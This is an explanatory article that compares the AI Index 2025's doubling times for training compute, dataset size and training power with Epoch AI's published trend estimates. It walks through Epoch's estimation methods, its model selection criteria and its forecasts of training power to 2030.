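# How fast AI training is growing: the AI Index 2025 doubling times compared with Epoch AI's estimates

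## What the AI Index reported and where its figures come from

The AI Index is a yearly statistical survey of artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The 2025 edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, appeared in April 2025 under the co-directors Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault. Its first chapter, on research and development, includes figures for the growth of training, the process by which a model acquires its parameters (internal numerical values) from data. It reports that the computation used in training doubles about every five months, the amount of training text every eight months, and the electrical power every year.

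Stanford took all three figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts trends in AI and supplies the AI Index with data on models and hardware.

### The three claims

In the body of the chapter, Stanford HAI credits Epoch separately for each figure. It reports that the training compute of notable models "doubles roughly every five months", that the training datasets of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, "double in size approximately every eight months", and that "the power required to train frontier AI models is doubling annually".

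Each sentence covers a different set of models. Notable models are those Epoch has selected as influential, whatever their size or purpose. Frontier models are those that ranked among the largest by training compute when they were released. An image-recognition network can be notable and so contribute to the compute trend, but it would not be counted in a statistic on language-model datasets. A much-cited small language model can also be notable, even if its training compute is far below the frontier.

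The list of highlights at the front of the chapter leaves out most of this detail. Stanford HAI gives all three figures there in one sentence, which begins "New research finds". It omits Epoch's name and the word "frontier", so a reader could easily take the power figure to cover notable models too. The web summary of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), has the same gaps.

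Even in the body of the report, Stanford HAI gives the compute and data trends only as doubling times, without annual growth rates. It gives no confidence interval for any of the three figures and doesn't state the period over which Epoch fitted each trend, though it remarks that the compute trend has been strongest in the last five years. The accompanying charts start in 2003 for compute, 2010 for data and 2011 for power, and all end in 2024, but Epoch may have fitted the trends over different periods. Annual growth rates for compute do appear two pages later, in a comparison of China with the rest of the world. Epoch found that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, against fivefold a year elsewhere since 2018. Fivefold a year is close to a doubling every five months, but it describes leading language models outside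 China, and Stanford HAI does not connect it with the figure for notable models.

The chapter refers readers to Chapter 2, on technical performance, for the relationship between computing resources and performance. Chapter 2 does not give a growth rate for training compute either, but it documents two developments that complicate that relationship. First, small models have improved. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had done so with 3.8 billion. Second, some models now do much more computation after training, while they answer, and counts of training compute exclude it. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem in steps before it replies, and its price per token (a word or a piece of a word) is six times that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

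### FLOP, training compute and doubling time

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training run. It excludes earlier test runs, which can also use a significant amount of computation.

Stanford HAI's charts show total training compute in petaFLOP, but a footnote could mislead readers by defining the unit as a speed, a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second. The chapter puts GPT-4o at 38 billion petaFLOP, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training, peaks at just under 10^15 operations per second, so a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to do that many operations. Under the footnote's definition, training GPT-4o would instead have taken about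 38 billion H100s running at once.

A doubling time is the number of months in which a steadily growing quantity becomes twice as large. Suppose the quantity multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* months it has multiplied by *g*^(*t*/12). The doubling time *T* is the value of *t* at which that factor equals 2:

*g*^(*T*/12) = 2, and therefore *T* = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

Rearranging the formula gives the annual growth factor for a doubling time of *T* months: *g* = 2^(12/*T*). A doubling time of five months means 12/5 = 2.4 doublings a year, which is growth by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. The other two figures can be converted the same way.

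| Quantity | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notable models | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Dataset size | Language models | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Power for training | Frontier models | 12 months | 2 times |

Rounding a doubling time can hide a large difference in growth. "Roughly five months" could mean anything from 4.5 to 5.5 months, or growth of 6.3 to 4.5 times a year, and the difference compounds. Over five years, a five-month doubling time gives 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold increase. A six-month doubling time, the rounded figure for notable models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* as of September 2025, gives 10 doublings, a 1,024-fold increase.

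The doubling time between two of the models that Stanford HAI names depends on which two are chosen, so it can't establish a trend. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took an estimated 470 petaFLOP to train. Training compute doubled about 26 times in the twelve years between AlexNet and GPT-4o in 2024, or once every 5.5 months. The original Transformer of 2017, the design on which nearly all current language models build, took around 7,400 petaFLOP, and starting from it gives a doubling every 3.8 months. Both calculations are correct, but the second gives faster growth because the Transformer took little compute to train for a model of its year.

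The chapter misdates one of its examples of dataset growth. Stanford HAI places the release of Meta's Llama 3.3, trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, in the summer of 2024, but the license text in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) gives the date as December 6, 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *6th December 2024*, wrote about the new model that same day and quoted the same token count from its documentation. Stanford HAI probably confused it with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's big summer release, which is the model labeled on the dataset chart and which Stanford HAI's timeline in Chapter 2 dates to July 23. The error moves the data point by four and a half months. The chapter also gives two earlier examples, the Transformer with about 2 billion tokens and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 with 374 billion. GPT-3 is 5.3 doublings below 15 trillion, so a doubling time calculated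 from GPT-3 and the misdated Llama model will be too short by a little under a month.

### How Epoch builds the database

Stanford HAI used a snapshot of Epoch's database dated March 17, 2025. The database then held about 900 notable models, the earliest from the 1950s.

Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must have reliable documentation, contain a component that learns, and have been trained, not just proposed. To count as notable, it must also meet at least one further test. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which predates the snapshot, any one of these was enough: a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, or wide use. By September 2025 Epoch AI also listed a development cost above one million dollars, and it has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000.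 In September 2025 a model counted as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute at the time of its release. Epoch AI later narrowed this to the top five.

The growth rate for notable models depends partly on these criteria. Models can qualify through citations or benchmark records, which brings in cheap academic models alongside expensive commercial ones, so the set is neither a random sample of AI models nor a list of the largest. The cost criterion favors models that were expensive to train, and when a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers to enter the version that used the most compute. If the mix of cheap and expensive models changes over the years, the trend changes too, even if no developer changes how it trains models. Stanford HAI adds that Epoch may overlook models from countries with less press coverage.

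Some developers publish their training compute, and Epoch then simply records it. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods.

Epoch prefers to count the operations, from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. When a language model processes one token, it performs about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. This gives six FLOP per parameter per token, and hence a widely used rule:

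training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and a single pass through 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For more detailed estimates, Epoch adds up the operations layer by layer. Its example is the original Transformer, which uses 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token before the tripling for the adjustment step. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or 7,000 petaFLOP. The AI Index figure is 7,400, a difference of about 6%.

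When the architecture or the data is unknown, Epoch can estimate training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by each chip's peak speed, then reduces the result because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak. OpenAI trained ImageGPT, an image model, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch assumed 30% utilization and a number format for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Because this method depends on such assumptions, Epoch prefers to count operations where it can.

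The remaining method needs no technical details from the developer. Epoch collects the benchmark scores of models whose compute it already knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. If a developer has better algorithms, it can reach the same score with less compute, and the curve then overstates the compute used. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

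Epoch calculates power by formula only where it knows the type and number of chips. It multiplies the number of chips by the power rating of each, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and then by a factor for cooling and other building overheads, which was 1.08 in 2025. A 700-watt H100 thus accounts for nearly 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch revised this formula in May 2025, according to its *Changelog*, so the power values in the March snapshot may not match it exactly.

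Epoch gives each record a confidence label based on the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. Since June 2024, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative" because Epoch had to infer its hardware and training time from secondhand reports.

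These margins are wide compared with a doubling time of five months. At that pace, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about seventeen months, and a factor of 30 about two years. A trend fitted to hundreds of models can still be far more precise than any one record if the errors are independent and fall on both sides. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem because they alter the trend's slope. Stanford HAI notes that companies now disclose less about training than they used to. This pushes Epoch toward weaker methods for the newest models, which strongly affect the slope because they sit at the end of the trend line.

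## Training compute: five months against Epoch's own trend estimates

Stanford HAI gives a five-month doubling time for notable models, which is growth of 5.3 times a year. Epoch's published estimates for notable models range from 4.1 to 4.7 times a year, but its estimate for frontier models between 2010 and 2024 is 5.3. Stanford HAI may have rounded a slower trend or used a faster one, and determining which requires knowing how Epoch fits its trends and to which models.

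### How Epoch fits a trend

Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch takes the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute *C*, sets it against the release date *t* in years, and finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error:

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* × *t*

The slope *b* is the number of powers of ten by which compute grows each year, so the annual growth factor is 10^*b*. With a slope of 0.7, for example, compute grows by a factor of 5.0 a year and doubles every 5.2 months.

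Epoch AI describes the method most fully in a 2024 analysis, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, which draws on 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch used bootstrapping to estimate how much a slope depends on which models are in the database. It drew 333 models at random from the 333, returning each one to the pool after the draw, so some models appeared several times and others not at all. It then fitted a new line to that sample and repeated the process 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes make up the 90% confidence interval.

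Such an interval does not cover systematic errors in the compute estimates, because every resample contains them too. It also leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to count and where to start the trend line. For training compute, those choices affect the result more than sampling does.

Individual models lie far from the trend line. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A week later, a group of universities and Google DeepMind released Octo-Base, a robot-control model that took 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 65,000 times less. Epoch AI counts both as notable. When Epoch later fitted a trend to 428 notable models, release date accounted for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The slope is still fairly precise because the fit includes hundreds of models.

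A rate calculated from only two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. With the exact release dates in Epoch's listing, the AI Index's own examples give a doubling every 5.3 months from AlexNet to GPT-4o and every 3.7 months from the Transformer to GPT-4o. But four weeks after the Transformer, Google published an image model called JFT that had used over 100 times as much compute, and JFT to GPT-4o gives 5.3 months. The Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-Large on the same day as GPT-4o, and AlexNet to Yi-Large gives 6.4 months.

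### Epoch's estimates side by side

The table gives Epoch's main fitted rates. The doubling times follow from the growth rates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months | 2024 |
| Notable | Since 2010 | 4.7 times | 4.3 to 5.2 | 5.4 months | Probably before September 2025 |
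| Notable | Since 2010 | 4.4 times | Not given | 5.6 months | September 2025 |
| Frontier (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months | 2024 |
| Frontier (top 10) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months | 2024 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months | 2024 |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months | 2024 |
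| Frontier language models (top 5) | Since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 | 5.2 months | November 2026 |

All the intervals are 90% intervals, except possibly the one for the top ten language models. Epoch labels that one 90% in the text of its 2024 analysis and 80% in the summary.

Growth of 5.3 times a year is well above Epoch's 2024 interval for notable models, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.5 to 6.4 months. Over five years, growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,160, and growth of 5.3 times a year multiplies it by about 4,180.

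### Where the five months could have come from

If Stanford HAI started from Epoch's 2024 analysis, rounding can't explain the five-month figure. A doubling time rounds to five months only if it is below 5.5 months, which means growth of more than 4.54 times a year. Epoch's central estimate is 4.1 times a year, and only the very top of its interval exceeds 4.54.

A newer fit would better explain the five-month figure. Epoch AI's page about the notable-model trend gives growth of 4.4 times a year at the top but 4.7 in the table of results further down. The 4.7 is probably left over from an earlier version, because the notes beside the table describe a database of over 2,700 models, and Epoch counted over 3,000 by September 2025. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide report from the investment firm BOND, includes a chart with a similar rate. The chart credits Epoch data of May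 2025 and shows the training compute of notable models growing 360% a year, which is a factor of 4.6 and a doubling every 5.45 months. At either 4.6 or 4.7, the doubling time rounds to five months. At the September 2025 rate of 4.4, it rounds to six, and Epoch AI's headline was "roughly every six months".

There is some evidence against this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which Epoch researchers co-wrote and published in the same month as the AI Index, still reports that the training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. But that figure is identical to the 2024 estimate, so the paper may have reused it.

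Another possibility is that Stanford HAI used a figure for frontier models to describe notable models. Growth of 5.3 times a year is a doubling every 5.0 months, which matches the Index's five months. The two categories would be easy to confuse, because Epoch's 2024 analysis has "frontier" in its title even though much of the text concerns notable models. But Stanford HAI keeps the two terms apart in the body of the chapter, and the chart next to the compute claim shows notable models.

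The five-month figure could also describe only recent years, since Stanford HAI adds that the trend has been especially pronounced in the last five. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tested whether growth among notable models had sped up by fitting a trend line that could bend once. The best fit put the bend in December 2018, with growth of about 5.6 times a year afterwards, or a doubling every 4.9 months. Epoch did not adopt this result. The bent line did better than the straight one in only 42% of the bootstrap samples, and the interval for the later growth rate ran from 3.9 to over 100,000 times a year. The upper end is so high because some samples put the bend in late 2023, leaving only a handful of models to determine the slope after it. Epoch concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than Stanford HAI's.

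The newer fit seems the most likely source, though the chapter doesn't confirm this. That explanation doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake, and BOND's chart shows that a similar rate was circulating within weeks of the AI Index. If the newer fit is the source, "roughly five months" is fair rounding, but converting it back gives growth of 5.3 times a year, which is above the fit's upper bound of 5.2.

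The estimated growth rate for notable models can drift partly because the newest entries differ from the older ones. In Epoch AI's listing, 36 of the 64 models from 2023 used less than 10^23 FLOP, compared with only two of the 22 released between January and early September 2025. Real growth explains some of that change, but academic models that qualify through citations also enter the database late. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch had identified no notable model from academia alone in 2024, and academic papers can take years to gain recognition. Until Epoch adds these models, the recent data includes too few low-compute models, which makes the estimated growth rate too high. A decline from 4.7 to 4.4 as the database grew would be consistent with this, though Epoch does not explain the revision.

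### AlphaGo and the slowdown around 2018

The frontier estimate of 5.3 times a year averages over two periods with different growth rates. Epoch AI found that a trend line with a bend fitted the frontier data better than a straight line in every bootstrap sample. Growth was faster before about 2018 and 4.2 times a year after it, though the bend could fall anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. A doubling time of five months therefore matches the frontier only if the early 2010s are included. Since 2018, the frontier's doubling time has been 5.8 months, nearly the same as for notable models.

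Epoch's figure of 4.2 leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two models DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and Epoch estimated at the time that they used far more compute than any other model from that year. When both are included, the trend line rises steeply up to them and then more slowly, at 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every 7.0 months.

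The estimate of recent growth also depends on whether the two parts of the trend line have to meet. If Epoch allows a jump between them, compute after the break grows by a factor of 4.8 a year without the AlphaGo models and about 4.4 with them. Four defensible ways of treating the data thus give recent doubling times between 5.3 and 7.0 months. Epoch summarized recent frontier growth as about 4 times a year but said it was not confident in that interpretation.

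AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master may no longer be outliers that distort the frontier trend. Epoch AI's later listing puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, both below the 6.6 × 10^21 it gives for GNMT, a Google translation system released a year earlier. Epoch has evidently revised its estimates or changed what it counts as training.

Epoch tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early deep-learning experiments used far less computing power than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. In a separate analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch estimated almost the same rate for the period after 2018, with a median of 4.17 times a year and an 80% range of 3.74 to 4.62.

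Epoch's growth estimate depends heavily on how it defines the frontier. Changing the number of top models has little effect, since the 2010 to 2024 growth rate stays between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20. Epoch's later move from the top 10 to the top 5 should therefore matter little. Before 2024, however, Epoch used a statistical threshold to select models trained with far more compute than the average for their time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the paper that led to the database, reported a doubling time of 9.9 months for these large-scale models between late 2015 and 2022, compared with 5.7 months for ordinary models since 2010. When Epoch applied the old threshold to its 2024 data, going back to 2010, it found growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3.

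### Language models catching up

Notable language models show by far the fastest growth in the table, at 9.5 times a year. Epoch attributes this to their low starting point. In 2017 the largest training runs were for other kinds of AI, such as image recognition and game playing, and language models were comparatively small. Developers scaled them up until, around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, they were the largest models of any kind. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. For the ten largest language models, Epoch found growth of about 10 times a year since 2017, but only 5.0 times a year after mid-2020.

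A line fitted to the training compute of language models from 2017 onward therefore measures the catch-up as well as the growth of the frontier. Narrowing the group further makes the estimate less reliable. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone appears to grow by a factor of 10.9 a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and its interval runs from 4.0 to 62.6. Across all of OpenAI's largest models, Epoch found growth by a factor of 5.3 a year.

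Stanford HAI's comparison of Chinese language models with those from the rest of the world also uses different starting dates. The rates work out to a doubling every 7.6 months in China and every 5.2 months elsewhere, but only the trend line for the rest of the world goes back to 2018, when language models outside China were still catching up. That may explain some of the difference, which a single global doubling time doesn't show.

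### Testing the rates on the largest models

Epoch also checked its rates by using them to predict the training compute of later models from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. At 4 times a year, the largest model should have reached 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and at 5 times a year, 8 × 10^25. Google released Gemini 1.0 Ultra that month, and its training compute is estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Trends fitted only to models from before GPT-3 would have been much less useful, because up to June 2020 notable models had grown 3.2 times a year and frontier models 6.9 times, which implies anything from about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Gemini.

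The same test can be applied to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, after the analysis. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year would give 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP by that date, and 5 times a year would give 1.2 × 10^27. The actual increase was 4.2 times a year, or a doubling every 5.8 months.

That is slower than the 5 times a year since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, which Epoch updated in November 2026. The choice of starting point explains much of the difference. GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as the previous record language model, Google's Meena, and about ten times as much as the next largest, T5-11B. Epoch fits its line to the top five models, so the line starts well below GPT-3 and rises more.

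Epoch puts the total increase along that line at about 10,000-fold. At 5 times a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so a line starting at the beginning of 2020 would reach only the autumn of 2025. The dashboard's rate is therefore probably based on models released by about the time of Grok 4, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of training compute growth in 2026.

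## Datasets and power: the other two figures, and whether the three fit together

Stanford HAI's figure for power still agrees with Epoch's estimates, but its figure for datasets no longer does. Epoch has raised its estimate of how fast language-model datasets are growing, even though the largest datasets have grown more slowly than its current estimate, and probably more slowly than its old one.

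### Dataset size

Epoch's own headline figure for language datasets in late 2024 was a doubling time of eight months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. A user called cheptsov opened *Notable AI Models*, an online discussion of Epoch's database, that October, and a commenter listed the headlines from Epoch's page. They also gave a doubling time of one year for frontier training power, and both figures match the AI Index. The headline for compute was "roughly every six months", so Stanford HAI did not take its five months from that version of the page.

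Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, doubling every 6.4 months. Over five years, the older rate multiplies a dataset by about 180 and the newer one by about 690. A still earlier analysis, *Trends in training dataset sizes*, put the growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 1.6, or a doubling every 18 months.

Epoch's table of language models, which runs from September 2010 to August 2025, allows a rough test. It lists GPT-3, released in May 2020, at 370 billion datapoints (words or tokens, depending on the entry) and Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, at 36 trillion. That is a 97-fold increase in 59 months, or 2.5 times a year, but other pairs of models give very different rates.

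| From | To | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 (390 billion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) | 92-fold | 15.8 months |
| Transformer, June 2017 (1.9 billion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) | 19,000-fold | 6.7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (370 billion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) | 97-fold | 8.9 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (370 billion) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 (150 trillion) | 405-fold | 7.2 months |

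Google's GNMT came almost four years before GPT-3 and had slightly more training data. Only the pair that starts with the Transformer, which had a small dataset even for its time, comes close to Epoch's current rate. The entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is doubtful because it is more than six times the entry for gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. It also exceeds the 130 trillion tokens that Stanford HAI gives for all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

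Epoch AI's table also introduces error by counting some datasets in words and others in tokens. A token is about three-quarters of a word. The table lists 9 trillion datapoints for Databricks' DBRX, but Epoch AI explains in its data on open-weight models that this is a word count, equivalent to 12 trillion tokens. Alibaba's recent models are listed in tokens. If the GPT-3 entry is a word count, the doubling time from GPT-3 to Alibaba's Qwen3 is about 9.5 months instead of 8.9.

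A changing mix of models probably explains why Epoch's fitted rate is so much faster. Epoch's table supports this explanation, though Epoch does not give it. Until about 2020, many notable language models were academic experiments that tested new designs with little compute on small standard texts, such as the Penn Treebank (about 930,000 words) and WikiText-2 (2 million). In the table, 11 of the 16 models from 2017 used fewer than 10 million datapoints, while all 19 from 2024 used at least 1.5 trillion.

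The largest dataset in the table grew from 130 billion datapoints in 2017 to 18 trillion in 2024, a doubling time of about 12 months. The median grew from 2 million to 7.6 trillion, a doubling time of less than four months. Many very small datasets in the earlier years pull the left end of Epoch's trend line down and make it steeper. The slope therefore partly reflects the disappearance of small academic models from the database, and it overstates how quickly any developer of large models added data.

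The same effect makes the estimate sensitive to which old models Epoch has included. *Trends in training dataset sizes* reported that small language datasets disappeared after 2014 or 2015, but warned that this might be an artifact of a small sample. The warning was right, since Epoch's later table includes models trained on the small WikiText-2 dataset as late as December 2020.

Neither rate can continue for long on human-written text. Stanford HAI puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens. Starting from Qwen3, a dataset would reach that size in late 2027 if it grew 2.8 times a year, or in spring 2027 if it grew 3.7 times a year. The revised version of Epoch's *Will we run out of data?* (2022) projects that training sets will match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can go further by generating synthetic text or training on the same text repeatedly,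 but repetition adds compute without enlarging the dataset.

### Power draw

For power, Epoch AI fitted a line to 45 frontier models released since 2010 and found growth of 2.1 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. That is a doubling every 11.2 months, so "doubling annually" is fair rounding. The result changes little with the number of models counted as frontier, at 2.2 times a year for the top five and 2.1 for the top 20. Across all notable models, Epoch found growth of 1.8 times a year, or a doubling every 14 months. By leaving out the word "frontier", Stanford HAI's highlights make the growth for notable models look somewhat faster than it was.

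Stanford HAI's own examples would suggest much faster growth. It gives 4,500 watts for the original Transformer and 25.3 million watts for Llama 3.1 405B, a doubling every 6.9 months. But the Transformer is as unrepresentative a starting point for power as it is for compute, since JFT drew nearly eight times as much by Epoch's estimate. The rate is slower starting from GPT-3, which Epoch puts at 4.8 megawatts. Epoch's figure for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, is 110 megawatts, which gives a doubling every 12.5 months. But GPT-3 is an unusually high starting point, since it drew 11 times as much power as Google's Meena had four months earlier.

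Power has grown more slowly than compute because developers now need less of it for each operation they perform in a given run. Epoch puts compute growth at around 4 times a year and identifies three offsetting changes over about ten years:

- Chips became 12 times as energy-efficient.
- Developers moved to number formats with fewer bits, which let a chip perform more operations with the same electricity. Epoch counts this as an 8-fold gain.
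- Training runs became four times as long, so developers needed fewer chips working at once.

Together these reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 12 × 8 × 4 = 384, or a factor of 1.8 a year if all three cover the full ten years. Epoch rounds this to "roughly 2x". Dividing compute growth of 4 times a year by 1.8 gives power growth of 2.2 times a year, which is at the top of the interval Epoch measured directly.

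Stanford HAI attributes the rise in power to larger datasets. Epoch attributes it to the number of chips, which is a better explanation. A larger dataset requires more operations, but a developer can perform them by adding chips or by running the same chips for longer, and only adding chips raises the power draw. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Epoch estimates that training drew 22 megawatts for Llama and 2.7 megawatts for DeepSeek-V3.

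### Longer runs, energy and the forecast for 2030

Energy is power multiplied by time, so the energy for a training run grows faster than its power draw if runs are also getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, it found a factor of 1.2 a year. AlexNet took five or six days to train in 2012, while Llama 3.1 405B took about 90 days.

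If power grows 2.1 times a year and training time 1.4 times, energy use grows 2.9 times a year and doubles every 7.7 months. For example, training Grok 3 drew about 5.8 times as much power as training GPT-4, and it also seems to have taken longer, around 120 days compared with 90 to 100. If both runs had used full power throughout, GPT-4 would have used about 43 gigawatt-hours and Grok 3 about 317, a 7.3-fold increase. Both totals are probably too high, since a data center does not draw its peak power all the time.

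Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and will eventually overtake a competitor whose run is still going. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, frontier models would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

This limit matters for forecasts of power. In August 2025, Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, published a forecast in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). It uses a simple relation:

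power growth = compute growth / (training-time growth × energy-efficiency growth)

With compute growing 4 times a year, training time 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, power grows 2.27 times a year, close to the historical trend. For the years to 2030, Epoch and EPRI assumed compute growth of 4.2 times a year and efficiency gains of 33 to 52%. They expected training time to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, so developers would have to add chips faster. Their central estimate is that power will grow 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. The largest training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. Annual doubling from the same start would give only about 3 gigawatts by early 2030.

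The upper part of the range assumes that developers will build larger clusters when runs stop lengthening. Epoch and EPRI acknowledge that developers might instead accept slower compute growth, in which case power would not accelerate. They also did not model in detail whether utilities could supply that much electricity. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, still describes frontier training power as roughly doubling every year and says it could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts.

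### Compute against data

The rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens links the compute and data figures. It applies to dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. If the rule holds, the growth rates multiply:

compute growth = parameter growth × token growth

Between DeepMind's Chinchilla, released in March 2022, and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, parameters rose from 70 billion to 405 billion and tokens from 1.4 trillion to 15.6 trillion. Multiplying the two increases gives a factor of 64, close to the factor of about 66 in Epoch's compute estimates. The match is not independent confirmation, because Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting operations, which relies on the same parameter and token counts.

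Dividing a compute rate by a data rate gives the parameter growth that would reconcile them.

| Compute growth per year | Data growth per year | Implied parameter growth per year | Parameter doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times (AI Index, notable models) | 2.8 times (AI Index) | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| 4.4 times (notable models since 2010) | 3.7 times (Epoch's current fit) | 1.2 times | 48 months |
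| 5 times (frontier language models since 2020) | 3.7 times (Epoch's current fit) | 1.4 times | 28 months |
| 9.5 times (notable language models, 2017 to 2024) | 3.7 times (Epoch's current fit) | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| 5 times (frontier language models since 2020) | 2.5 times (GPT-3 to Qwen3) | 2.0 times | 12 months |

The AI Index's compute and data rates are compatible, since together they imply that parameters double every 13 months, which is plausible. But this is a weak test, because almost any pair of rates will pass if compute grows faster than data, and the implied doubling times here range from nine months to four years. The two rates also cover different sets of models, as only the data rate is limited to language models. The compute growth rate of 9.5 times a year comes from the most similar set of models, but it covers a shorter period than the data trend and includes the catch-up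 years before mid-2020.

Dataset size can also differ from the number of tokens a model processes. Dividing GPT-3's estimated compute of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP by six times its 175 billion parameters gives an estimate of about 295 billion tokens processed, fewer than the 374 billion in its dataset.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one, so only some of their parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 670 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so applying the rule to the total would overstate its compute 18-fold. For such models, the implied growth refers to active parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 in models whose parameters can be downloaded. If these models' datasets grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, their active parameters grew by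 a factor of only 1.2, and if the datasets grew by a factor of 2.8, the number of active parameters shrank.

### Compute against power

A hardware breakdown gives a better test, because it connects compute to power through the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated three growth rates for frontier models since 2018:

- Chip speed grew 1.41 times a year.
- The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year.
- Training time grew 1.53 times a year.

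Multiplying the three growth rates gives compute growth of 3.6 times a year. Epoch's direct estimate for the same period is 4.17 times a year, and 3.6 is just below its 80% range. The gap exists mainly because Epoch doesn't know the chip type, number of chips and training time for every model, so each rate is based on a slightly different set of models. For models with all three values, Epoch multiplied the values before fitting a trend and got 4.27 times a year, which does not differ significantly from the direct estimate.

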